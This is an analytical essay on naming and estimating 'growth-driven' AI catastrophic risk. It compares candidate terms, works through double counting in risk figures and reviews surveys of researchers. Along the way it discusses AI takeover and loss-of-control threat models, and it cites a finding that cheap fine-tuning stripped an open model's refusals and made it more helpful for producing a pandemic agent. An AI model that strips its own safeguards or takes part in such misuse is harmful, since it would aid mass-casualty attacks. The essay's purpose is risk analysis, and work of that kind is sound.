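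In the new-weapon case, whether the consequences flow through AI depends on which failure we start from. If the failure is that governments let AI speed up physics and chemistry for a decade without preparing for the results, the consequences pass through the AI-run laboratories to the weapon and the war. If the failure is that two governments could not settle a border dispute peacefully, the consequences run from the leaders to the weapon to the cities. They don't flow through AI, because the AI research is already over.

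The war case has the same ambiguity, since the failure could be that one country kept an AI boom to itself or that its rival decided to attack. "AI-caused" does not help either, because people disagree about whether AI caused these wars. So the broad meaning of "AI risk" may or may not include growth-driven risk, and a writer who wants to include it has to say so.

### What a good name has to do

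A name for growth-driven risk should meet four conditions:

1. It makes a true causal claim. "AI-caused war" fails if AI only brought forward a war that would have happened anyway, unless the writer counts hastening as causing.
2. It includes the right cases. The ordinary meaning of the words should cover the new weapon and the war and leave out the takeover, the pathogen and displacement.
3. People understand it on first hearing, because many of them will never see the definition.
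4. It does not presuppose a forecast. Someone who expects the world economy to grow at 6% should be able to discuss the danger without first agreeing that it will grow at 30%.

These conditions are hard to meet all at once. "Catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated growth in which no AI system does the harm" meets most of them but is too long for regular use. A short name leaves out part of the definition, and people tend to fill the gap with what they already associate with the words.

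The table gives scores for nine candidate names. The scores are judgements about ordinary English and how writers already use the terms. They don't come from a test on readers.

| Name | True causal claim? | Right cases? | Clear on first hearing? | Free of a forecast? | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, used broadly | Partly | No | No | Yes | A rogue AI system |
| Indirect AI risk | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Lesser side effects, such as lost jobs |
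| AI-driven risk | No | No | No | Yes | An AI system does the harm |
| AI-enabled risk | Partly | No | No | Yes | People use AI to do the harm |
| Growth-driven risk | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | The pursuit of economic growth drives AI |
| Technology explosion risk | Partly | Partly | No | No | Something blows up |
| Acceleration risk | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | AI itself improves too fast |
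| Transition risk | No | Partly | No | Yes | The arrival of superintelligence |
| Technological risk | Yes | No | No | Yes | Dam failures and chemical leaks |

### Names that put AI first

"AI-driven" is the worst of these names because its obvious meaning is the wrong one. An AI-driven car is one that AI steers, so an AI-driven catastrophe sounds like one that AI steers too. New Space Economy (2025) uses the phrase this way, tracing nearly every "AI-driven catastrophe" to AI systems whose goals go wrong. In their three-way division, Sienicki and Sienicki also reserve "AI-driven" for harm to which the system's own decisions contribute.

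"AI-enabled" suggests that someone is using AI as a tool. An abstract of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) warns of "AI-enabled global totalitarianism", meaning that a state or company uses AI to dominate everyone else. In one sense AI did enable the new weapon, since states would not have had it in 2045 otherwise. But most people who heard the term would think of the pathogen first, and in the war case the attacker used nothing that AI had enabled.

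"Indirect AI risk" is a better name. It correctly places AI some distance from the harm, and it resembles a published term, the class of "indirect effects" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. But AI can contribute indirectly in many ways, so the name could also cover displacement and pollution from data centres. "Indirect" can also sound like "less important", even though these risks include nuclear war.

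### Names based on growth, speed or technology

"Growth-driven risk" separates the five cases well, because the new weapon and the war have growth in common. But the name leaves out AI, so a newcomer may think of climate change. People also dispute whether growth drives the risk. Someone who thinks a weapon is dangerous whenever it arrives could reasonably say that it doesn't, since growth may have changed only the date of the war.

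A reader can also get the causal order in "growth-driven risk" backwards. In Resilience's *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026), Dave Rollo, who works for a group critical of economic growth, argues that the pursuit of growth pushes companies to build dangerous AI. He calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania", by which he mainly means the danger that people lose control of a superintelligent system. His readers would naturally use "growth-driven risk" as a name for that loss of control.

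An economist might find the term confusing for a different reason. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, describes the arrival of transformative AI as a threshold beyond which civilisation will either greatly speed up its growth or vanish. In that framework, fast growth is what people get if they survive, so it would be odd to name a catastrophe after it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's "technology explosion" would work for the new weapon if the audience had read their paper. It fits the war less well, because the rival mainly fears the other country's economy. The word "explosion" also ties the danger to a particular scale of change, and some people will take it literally in a discussion of weapons.

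The term "acceleration risk" rightly implies that something sped up without specifying how much, but it also leaves unclear what sped up. Many people will think of AI capabilities, and a company that rushed its tests because AI was advancing so quickly might well cause an AI takeover, which is a risk from AI itself. The term may also sound like an attack on people who want technology to advance faster, because they are called "accelerationist". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and list "accelerationist growth models" among the bold and often unsubstantiated claims they found.

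"Transition risk" already has several meanings. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it for the risk from developing dangerous new technologies, which excludes the war case because nobody in it develops one. In banking, it refers to losses from the shift to a low-carbon economy. New Space Economy writes about surviving the transition to superintelligence, where the risk is AI takeover.

"Technological risk" is accurate but far too broad, as it covers a burst dam as well as a new weapon. It might still appeal to someone who accepts Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn and thinks AI changes only how fast people draw them. On that view, the danger comes from the technology drawn, so a name that leaves out AI is more accurate.

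None of the nine names meets all four conditions, and only "indirect AI risk" and "acceleration risk" avoid failing any outright. "Indirect AI risk" describes the cause more accurately, so it is probably the best short name for people who will never read a definition. "Growth-driven risk" is better in a long text that defines it once, because readers can then use its ordinary meaning to remember which cases belong. The definition should say that AI drives the growth, not the other way round.

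### The case for one broad name

A writer could also leave the class unnamed and call all five cases AI risk. *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, an online essay, gives a reason in its subtitle, which describes AI risk as "all other anthropogenic risks, only faster". Nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate change all came from human intelligence. AI would greatly increase the supply of intelligence, so it would bring more such dangers sooner, including some that people would eventually have created anyway. Anyone who considers nuclear weapons an existential risk should therefore consider advanced AI one too.

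The essay allows an exception if AI helps defenders much more than attackers, though intelligence has not produced a satisfactory balance between the two so far. The essay also assumes that AI is similar enough to human intelligence for the comparison to hold, and that nuclear weapons are products of intelligence and not of something else about people.

A broad name is useful because it can cover dangers that don't involve a rogue AI. Nielsen worries that people who find a rogue AI implausible then dismiss the whole danger, but the argument from nuclear weapons doesn't require them to believe in one. A broad name also avoids the difficulty of separating pathogens from new weapons, since on this view both are familiar dangers that arrive early.

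Adjectives can make a broad name more precise. Kasirzadeh, for example, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" AI existential risk. Similarly, one could use "growth-driven AI risk" alongside "AI takeover risk". "Growth-driven AI risk" would also put AI back into the name, but Rollo's readers would be even more likely to misunderstand it.

But the broad meaning is hard to keep in view, even in the essay. After the opening argument, most of the text is about AI systems that might develop self-interest and values unlike ours, so a reader could easily finish it thinking that AI risk means AI takeover.

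Speeding up dangerous inventions is also not enough by itself to justify naming the risk after AI. A government that doubled its research budget would bring some dangerous inventions forward too, but people don't name that risk after the budget. If AI only speeds up invention, the case for naming the risk after it depends on the size of the speedup. The name would probably be justified if AI fit a century of invention into a decade, but not if it sped up invention only slightly.

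Barnett's worry about lumping unlike problems together is stronger here than in the original dispute. An AI company can work on all technical accidents by changing its systems, even if, as Dai could answer, they are a mixed class too. It can't prevent the war by retraining a model. So one broad name makes sense for deciding whether to slow AI down, since all five cases bear on that decision, but it is less useful for deciding who should do what.

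### What happened to three earlier proposals

The dispute over "slow takeoff" shows the risk of choosing a name with an obvious wrong meaning. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being about as capable as people to being far more capable. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, popularised "slow takeoff" for a version in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. "Slow" here means without a sudden jump, but a doubling in four years is still growth of about 19% a year, more than six times the present rate.

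*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a forum post from about 2024, argues that people who hear "slow takeoff" assume they have more time. A smooth takeoff might even finish earlier than a sudden one, because useful AI would help build better AI from early on. The post predicts that policymakers will make the same mistake, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. It describes "continuous" and "discontinuous" as accurate but says they have too many syllables to catch on.

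Commenters objected that "smooth" sounds pleasant and may make people think they will have time to react. Some said the length of the takeoff mattered more than its shape, and others cared most about whether one company would get far ahead of the rest. One commenter thought any pair of words gave too little information and preferred to state a start point, an end point and the time between them. Another suspected that people were confused about takeoff itself, in which case new words would not help much.

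The author had already proposed "smooth" and "sharp" and was annoyed that people still said "slow" seven years later. Shah had been advocating "continuous takeoff" in the meantime. When he told others to follow common usage during the argument over "AI risk", Barnett teased him about it. The 2024 post polled readers on a list of paired terms that grew to more than a dozen pairs, including "hare" and "tortoise". A commenter pointed out that someone who wants to change the vocabulary should settle on an option first.

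The problem with "existential risk" was that its definition is broader than outsiders expect. In a 2020 interview reproduced in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Andrew Critch said he preferred to keep the term for human extinction and to call other very bad outcomes "societal-scale risks". People can agree much more easily on what extinction is than on which futures are as bad as extinction, and he did not want disagreement about those futures to divide people who could work together. Even extinction has unclear cases. If everyone replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind, people could disagree about whether humanity had survived.

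Another proposal, on an effective altruism forum, was to discuss extinction separately from "stagnation", in which humanity survives but never achieves what it could. Most moral views give strong reasons to prevent extinction, but far fewer treat a limited future as a comparable disaster, so using one name for both might weaken the case for preventing extinction. A commenter replied that people usually worry more about a future that goes wrong than about stagnation. The proposer then suggested four classes instead of two.

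Scholars still use the broad meaning of "existential risk". Kasirzadeh's 2024 paper includes catastrophes that cripple civilisation beyond recovery as well as those that kill everyone. By contrast, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes a one-sentence public statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people in 2023, that refers to "the risk of extinction from AI" and calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks". This wording is close to Critch's, but that does not show that he influenced it. The statement also lists nuclear war separately from AI, so it is unclear how its signatories would classify a nuclear war provoked by an AI boom.

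The term "AI accidents" was meant to make the subject sound less strange. In about 2017, an essay on the same forum recommended it in place of "AI risk" for unintended harm from badly designed systems. Such accidents range in severity from a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner to a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal. People who doubted the superintelligence scenario could still support work on the less extreme accidents. The essay also noted that engineers speak of car accidents and bridge collapses, not of "car risk" or "bridge risk".

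Most objections to "AI accidents" were that the phrase would sound too mild. Readers might think of robots bumping into things, and researchers with ordinary projects might relabel them to get funding, as many chemists did with "nanotechnology". People might also agree to prevent "AI accidents" with self-driving cars in mind and later find that they had agreed to something else. One critic thought "accident" was the wrong word, because an accident interrupts a system's normal operation, whereas the fear is that an advanced system will be destructive when it operates normally.

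The word "accident" did catch on, but not as a replacement for "AI risk". By 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported, the prevailing approach was to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. The 2017 essay may have had little influence on this, since others were already writing about accidents. Later, a commenter on Krueger's post against the division repeated the old complaint that the word "sounds minor". The commenter doubted that "recklessness risk" would be better, because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that it was about somebody else.

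According to Critch, the term "AI safety" had a similar history. Before 2018, it was hard to talk about bad outcomes at all, so people who feared extinction used the term as a euphemism. Later he heard people claim that keeping self-driving cars from crashing was not really AI safety.

In these disputes, people rarely gave up a term they already used, even when they accepted that it was misleading. They more readily adopted a word for something they had not yet named, as they did with "accident". This is mildly encouraging for growth-driven risk, which has no old name to abandon. But the proposals for "takeoff" multiplied because people wanted to name different things, and the same could happen here if some writers care about new weapons and others about wars between unequal powers.

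### Wording for three situations

In a research paper that will use the term repeatedly, a definition can do most of the work:

We use "growth-driven risk" to mean catastrophic risk that arises because AI speeds up technological or economic growth, when no AI system carries out the harm and nobody uses one to do so. The term does not assume any particular rate of growth.

In a newspaper article or a talk, it is usually better to describe the danger and leave out the label:

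> "AI could speed up science so much that countries acquire terrible new weapons before they have agreed on how to control them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted."

Writers who prefer the broad name can keep it if they state which cases they include and what they are comparing:

> I use "AI risk" to mean the risk of any existential catastrophe that would probably not have happened if AI had advanced much more slowly. This includes a takeover by AI systems and a war that people start and fight themselves because AI has made one country far richer than its rival.

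## Estimating the risk without counting it twice

The probability a writer gives for "AI risk" depends on which cases the phrase includes. Readers may add that number to someone else's figures for pandemics or nuclear war. If the AI figure already includes pandemics caused by pathogens that AI helped to design, they count those pandemics twice.

### One total, several figures for AI

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 20%. We sort futures by the catastrophe that happens first, so that we count each future only once. The 20% is invented, and the example leaves out displacement to keep the arithmetic short.

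| Catastrophe | Percentage points | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 8 | Agent |
| Pathogen | 4 | Instrument |
| New weapon | 3 | Accelerator of invention |
| War | 2 | Background condition |
| Anything without AI | 3 | None |
| Total | 20 | |

AI risk is 8% if the term means only catastrophes in which AI is the agent, 12% if it also covers those in which AI is an instrument, and 17% if it covers every catastrophe in which AI plays some part. Growth-driven risk is the difference between the last two figures, 5%. Three people could therefore quote 8%, 12% and 17% while agreeing on how likely each catastrophe is. A journalist who reported that experts put AI risk at "between 8% and 17%" would be presenting their different definitions as uncertainty about the future.

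None of these figures is the amount of risk that AI adds, because some of the catastrophes would have happened without it. Suppose that 3 of the 9 points of risk from the pathogen, the new weapon and the war would exist this century even without AI. Adding the 3 points that never involved AI gives a total risk of 6% in a world without AI, so AI adds 14 points.

The 14-point figure is correct only if AI prevents no disasters. If AI helped people avert some, so that the last class would be 5 points without AI instead of 3, the world without AI would have a total risk of 8% and AI would add only 12 points. Counting the catastrophes in which AI plays a part cannot show this effect, because the disasters AI prevented are not among them. The sum also leaves out the possibility that people who escape a takeover in 2050 die in a pandemic in 2070.

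Suppose someone reads that AI risk is 17% and adds separate figures for the other four classes: 4 for pathogens, 3 for new weapons, 2 for war and 3 for disasters without AI. The result is 29% instead of 20%, because 9 points are counted twice. Any of the three definitions gives the right total if one adds only the classes it leaves out (8 + 12, 12 + 8 or 17 + 3). The mistake is hard to spot because the other figures usually have labels like "biorisk" or "nuclear risk" that don't mention AI.

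### Why shares of the blame can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists have a measure for how much of a disease a given cause accounts for. The attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the cause. If R is the risk now and R₀ is the risk without the cause, it equals

(R − R₀) / R.

For AI in the invented example, this is (20 − 6) / 20, or 70%.

Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%, so everything else may account for more than the remaining 30%. A standard example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most protein. Untreated children suffer brain damage, and a special diet from early infancy largely prevents it. The damage requires both the inherited disorder and an ordinary diet, so each accounts for practically all the cases. The fractions correctly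 add up to nearly 200%, because removing either cause would prevent the same cases.

Most catastrophes also need several causes. Suppose lasting peace between the great powers would prevent both the new-weapon catastrophe and the war, which make up 5 of the 20 points, or 25%. Suppose too that strict controls on synthetic DNA would prevent the pathogen, which is another 20%. With AI's 70%, the sum is already 115%, without counting whatever causes the three points without AI. A government can use each percentage to judge how much one policy would achieve by itself, but it can't add them to find how much the policies would achieve together.

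Ord's estimate that great-power war contributes about a tenth of existential risk includes many sorts of catastrophe that a war would make more likely, among them AI takeovers. Adding it to a list of risks as a separate item would therefore count those catastrophes twice.

### Ord's list and the order of arrival

Ord's list in *The Precipice* divides risk into classes that are meant to add up, at least roughly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Ord's figures for the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. The right-hand column, which is not Ord's, shows where the five cases would most naturally go.

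| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | About 1 in 10 | Takeover |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Pathogen |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | New weapon |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | Perhaps displacement |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | War |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | None |

Ord sorts risks mostly by what does the damage, so his list doesn't show how much risk comes from AI speeding up other technologies. If AI speeds up biology, some of the risk from engineered pandemics also counts as risk involving AI, and the same is true of the unforeseen risks. On these figures, AI risk is 10% if it means takeover, but it could be anywhere from 10% to about 18% if it means any catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and the list doesn't show where in that range it falls.

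The number for the war case is very small because Ord counts only existential catastrophes. It would be much larger in a list of catastrophic risks.

McAleese combines the three rows for dangerous technologies other than AI. Treating them as independent, he gets a total risk of about 8%, since

1 − (29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50) ≈ 0.084.

He concludes that AI may be about as dangerous this century as all the other new technologies together. He wants to know whether it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive sooner or later. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from the other technologies, so humanity would face only the risk from AI if superintelligence came first, but would have to survive the others and then AI if it came last.

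With his round figures, the total risk is 10% if AI comes first. If AI comes last, it is 8% plus 10% of the remaining 92%, or about 17%. But a delay also allows more alignment research. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. For the total risk to be the same in both cases, AI's own risk would have to fall from 10% to about 2% during the delay, which would take about eight years at that rate. McAleese stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

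He estimates that the older dangers of nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters add only about 0.003 points of existential risk a year, roughly 1/300 of what a year of alignment research removes. The case for developing AI quickly therefore depends almost entirely on the risks from other new technologies. He prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could change the order in which technologies arrive without reducing the time for alignment research.

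Growth-driven risk makes the ordering much less clear. In the new-weapon case, AI well short of superintelligence speeds up physics and chemistry, so a country that hurries towards superintelligence also brings the new weapons closer. The dangerous technologies may then arrive in the same few years as the AI meant to protect people from them. In that case the 8% is partly a consequence of AI progress, and it doesn't make much sense to compare it with AI's 10% as if they were separate risks.

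Ord published his figures in 2020 and McAleese wrote in August 2022, both before ChatGPT was released. Their figures are now more useful as examples of how to divide up the risk than as estimates of its size.

### An estimate for catastrophes without loss of control

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum post from May 2023, gives a figure for something closer to growth-driven risk. It was an entry in an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, which its writers thought was paying too much attention to misaligned AI. The post estimates the chance of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. It defines AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional.

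The post's estimate starts with two forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would come from "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". Multiplying these gives about 17%. Dividing that by 65%, the post's figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, gives 26%.

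They then split the 26% according to whether people lose control of an AI system. To do this, they imagine futures that vary in how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system dominates and whether the systems are aligned. They assign each future a probability and judge how often humanity could recover.

| | Loss of control | No loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% |
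| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 9.1% | 16.9% |

The two classes are almost equal for existential catastrophes. If recoverable catastrophes count too, the class without loss of control is nearly twice as large. So readers of the same table could set different priorities depending on whether they care only about existential risk or about all catastrophes.

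The 6.0% probably includes some growth-driven risk, but it is not an estimate of that risk. It covers ill intent or misuse of AI that people still control. Examples include engineered pandemics, new weapons of mass destruction and strategic changes that make conflict more likely. These three would all count as growth-driven risks. The examples also include stable totalitarianism and a future that permanently falls short of what humanity could have achieved.

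They have a rule for mixed cases. If a misaligned AI system damages public reasoning and a nuclear war follows, they count the case only as loss of control. This prevents double counting within the table, but it makes the loss-of-control column larger than if they counted such cases in another column.

The Metaculus figure is a bigger problem. In the forecasts as the post presents them, AI accounts for 46% of the probability, and nuclear war and biological risks account for most of the rest. A forecaster thinking about a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen had to choose between AI and biology. If most chose biology, the 46% covers mainly rogue AI, and the post reassigns nearly two thirds of it to pandemics and wars that forecasters had already counted under other categories. The post's figure for loss of control would then be too low, and its figure for catastrophes from AI-driven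 technological growth would leave out most of them.

The division by 65% is also doubtful, because it requires every AI catastrophe before 2100 to follow AGI by 2070. Some might happen without AGI or after it arrives later, in which case 26% is too high. The writers are somewhat reassured that their total for existential catastrophe, 11.7%, is close to the 12% they derive from Metaculus alone. But both calculations begin with the same 17%, so their agreement is weak evidence. The writers acknowledge that they used single numbers throughout instead of ranges, and that reviewers of one earlier report on AI risk gave estimates about six orders of magnitude apart.

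### How surveys have worded the question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about extinction in several wordings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results for 2022 and 2023. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions about extinction, and all were asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be.

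| What people estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The effects of human-level AI are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

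Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Yet the median estimate is 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one. Subtracting to find the risk without loss of control would give 5 − 10 = −5 percentage points.

Different people answered each question, and the gap between the medians may reflect rounding. Most people give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them answer 10% or higher. The share who did so was 47% on one question and 51% on the other, a difference small enough that chance could account for much of it. Mentioning loss of control may also have reminded people of a particular story and made extinction seem more likely.

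The time period a question covers seems to affect the answers a little. A commenter in the forum thread *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* thought some of the difference between answers arose because one question specified 100 years and another had no time limit. The commenter also found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

Another edition came out in September 2026, using answers AI Impacts had collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of the replies. The median answer to the general question about AI advances was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 people gave at least 10%.

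In 2023, 47% of people had already given at least 10% to the general question, so a shift of a few percentage points in that share was enough to move the median to the next round number, doubling it. Portfolio also reports AI Impacts' warning that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find participants.

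The phrase "future AI advances causing" extinction is broad enough to include a war over an AI-driven boom, but nobody knows how many respondents had such a war in mind. Elsewhere in the 2024 survey, between 69% and 72% thought that AI helping dangerous groups to obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for the two scenarios with misaligned AI. So respondents may well have included the pathogen case in their answers about extinction. But as Grace and colleagues point out about the 2023 version of the question about concern, people may call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

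None of the eleven scenarios on the 2023 list was about war between states or inventions that arrive too quickly. In a separate question, respondents gave a median chance of 80% that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster 30 years after human-level AI, but AI Impacts did not ask them whether this growth might lead to a catastrophe.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question. The median answer was again 10%, which is weak evidence about the risk, since the models learned from human writing that includes earlier surveys and debates. But the paper also asked each model to choose the most likely primary cause from four categories, including loss of control. Human surveys could ask a similar question. It would work better if people divided their overall estimate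 among the causes, because naming only the primary cause doesn't show how much weight they give to the others.

### Counting deaths or counting lost control

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters and later checks them, uses a death toll instead. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or a little over 800 million people.

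This changes which of the five cases can count. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be large enough for the institute's question, but it would fit AI Impacts' wording only if humanity never recovered. Displacement could permanently disempower people without killing anyone, so it fits AI Impacts' wording but not a question about deaths. Since each question can include cases the other excludes, neither figure is an upper limit on the other.

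A death toll also doesn't settle whether a war provoked by an AI boom is "caused by AI".

Estimates tend to be lower when the question covers only extinction. Grace and colleagues report a 2022 forecasting tournament in which people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. The AI Impacts medians are higher, but its questions also included disempowerment and mostly had no deadline. The tournament and AI Impacts also had different respondents, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to wording.

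At the other extreme, some surveys use thresholds so low that an ordinary disaster would reach them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

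Adding the probabilities of the 18 risks gives more than 180%, so the sum can't be a probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more if the risks were independent, but it could be barely above 10% if they overlapped completely. The list has separate entries for "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks", and one AI-assisted pathogen could plausibly belong to both. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of such risks, also has a category for dangerous capabilities. The category's description, as reproduced in *Unmitigated?* (2026), covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and failures in AI systems, so it includes both the pathogen and an AI takeover. Such categories are fine for ranking concerns, which was the purpose of the expert study, but adding their probabilities doesn't give the total risk.

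### What to state with an estimate

Most of these problems disappear if the person giving a number adds four pieces of information.

1. **The class.** Say which catastrophes count, what part AI has to play in them and how bad they have to be. In the invented example, "17%" needs the explanation that it includes wars in which AI takes no part in the fighting.

2. **The comparison world.** If the number is meant to show how much risk AI adds, say what would have happened instead. The 14 points in the example come from comparing the actual future with one that has no advanced AI. A comparison with slower AI progress would probably give a smaller figure.

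3. **The period, and any conditions.** Recent estimates by people at AI companies show how easily these get lost. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the article gives the period as "within the next decade", but the summary above it has "this decade", which could be less than half as long. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no period at all. It also quotes a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, on condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One can't conclude from these numbers alone that Williams is the most pessimistic of the three, since the others might give higher figures under his condition.

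4. **The overlaps.** Say which other published risks share cases with this one, and where mixed cases go. For the 17% in the example, the note could be very short: "Includes 9 points that also appear under pandemics, new weapons and war. Do not add them again."

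## What the choice of name does to research and public understanding

People usually estimate "AI risk" to decide what to do about it, and the name can affect both the estimate and the decision. Someone who takes "AI risk" to mean AI takeover will probably want more work on alignment. If they also consider new weapons and war, they will notice that even perfectly aligned AI could lead to both.

Nielsen argues in an April 2025 essay that many people have focused on the wrong danger and that some have chosen the wrong work as a result.

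### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen assumes that someone has built superintelligence and considers how most of humanity might then die. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks the system to design a virus and help release it. Its developers could train it to refuse, but he doesn't expect that safeguard to last, because armed forces and open-source groups will want systems without it and it is cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

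The virus is one candidate for what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. Another is mirror bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. A third is nuclear weapons simple enough for small groups to build. These would not end humanity by themselves, but their use could escalate into a large nuclear war. Nielsen claims that nothing in nature rules out a recipe for ruin, and that superintelligence could quickly find what might otherwise take centuries to discover, but he doesn't claim to know that such a recipe exists. His idea is a stricter version of Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which also covers technologies that are expensive and difficult to make.

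He accepts the objection that this is a worry about science and technology rather than about AI. In his view, AI matters because it speeds up the discoveries and lets far more people use them. A takeover is one more way somebody, or something, could gain overwhelming destructive power.

His category is therefore wider than growth-driven risk. It groups the takeover, the pathogen and the new weapon, and it matters little whether an AI system or a person does the harm. The war fits less well because its weapons are old.

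### Do doubts about rogue AI lead people to dismiss the whole danger?

Nielsen's first conclusion is that many people find a rogue system implausible and so wrongly dismiss existential risk from AI. He is right that this would be a mistake, because ruling out one route to catastrophe doesn't rule out the others. But his evidence that people reason this way is mostly impressions. For example, he describes the psychologist Steven Pinker as broadly sympathetic to concerns about existential risk but irritated by the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

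*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, offers some support for his view. 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts who held one of these views tended to hold the other. We would expect this if disbelief in rogue AI led people to dismiss the risk, but the correlation could have other causes. Field suspects that unfamiliarity with the safety literature explains part of the skepticism. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

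Experts can also consider a risk overstated without dismissing it. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent said that people attribute it to rogue AI instead of slow damage to society.

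In the Noahpinion post *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics blogger Noah Smith writes that a robot uprising is highly unlikely in the near future, partly because AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years. Yet he has become much more worried about catastrophe, and AI-assisted bioterrorism worries him most. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were also more concerned about such misuse than about misaligned AI.

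Other doubters, such as Bareis and colleagues, object to letting speculative futures guide policy at all, and want more attention to who owns AI systems, what infrastructure they depend on and how they fit into society. Neither Nielsen's version nor a new name would answer their objection, because an undiscovered recipe for ruin and a century of progress in a decade are also speculative.

Nielsen's first conclusion probably holds for only some people. It should hold best for those whose only objection is that machines don't develop ambitions. Even they might think only of bioterrorism, as Smith largely does, and not consider a war that AI indirectly provokes.

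### Does alignment work speed up the danger?

Nielsen's second conclusion is more provocative. He thinks much alignment work brings dangerous capabilities closer without making the world less vulnerable to them. His argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment makes AI systems more useful and more acceptable, so they sell better.
2. Sales attract money and talented people, which speeds up progress towards superintelligence.
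3. Other groups reuse the same techniques to build systems with fewer limits.
4. Dangerous technologies therefore arrive sooner, while treaties, policing and biological defences develop no faster than before.

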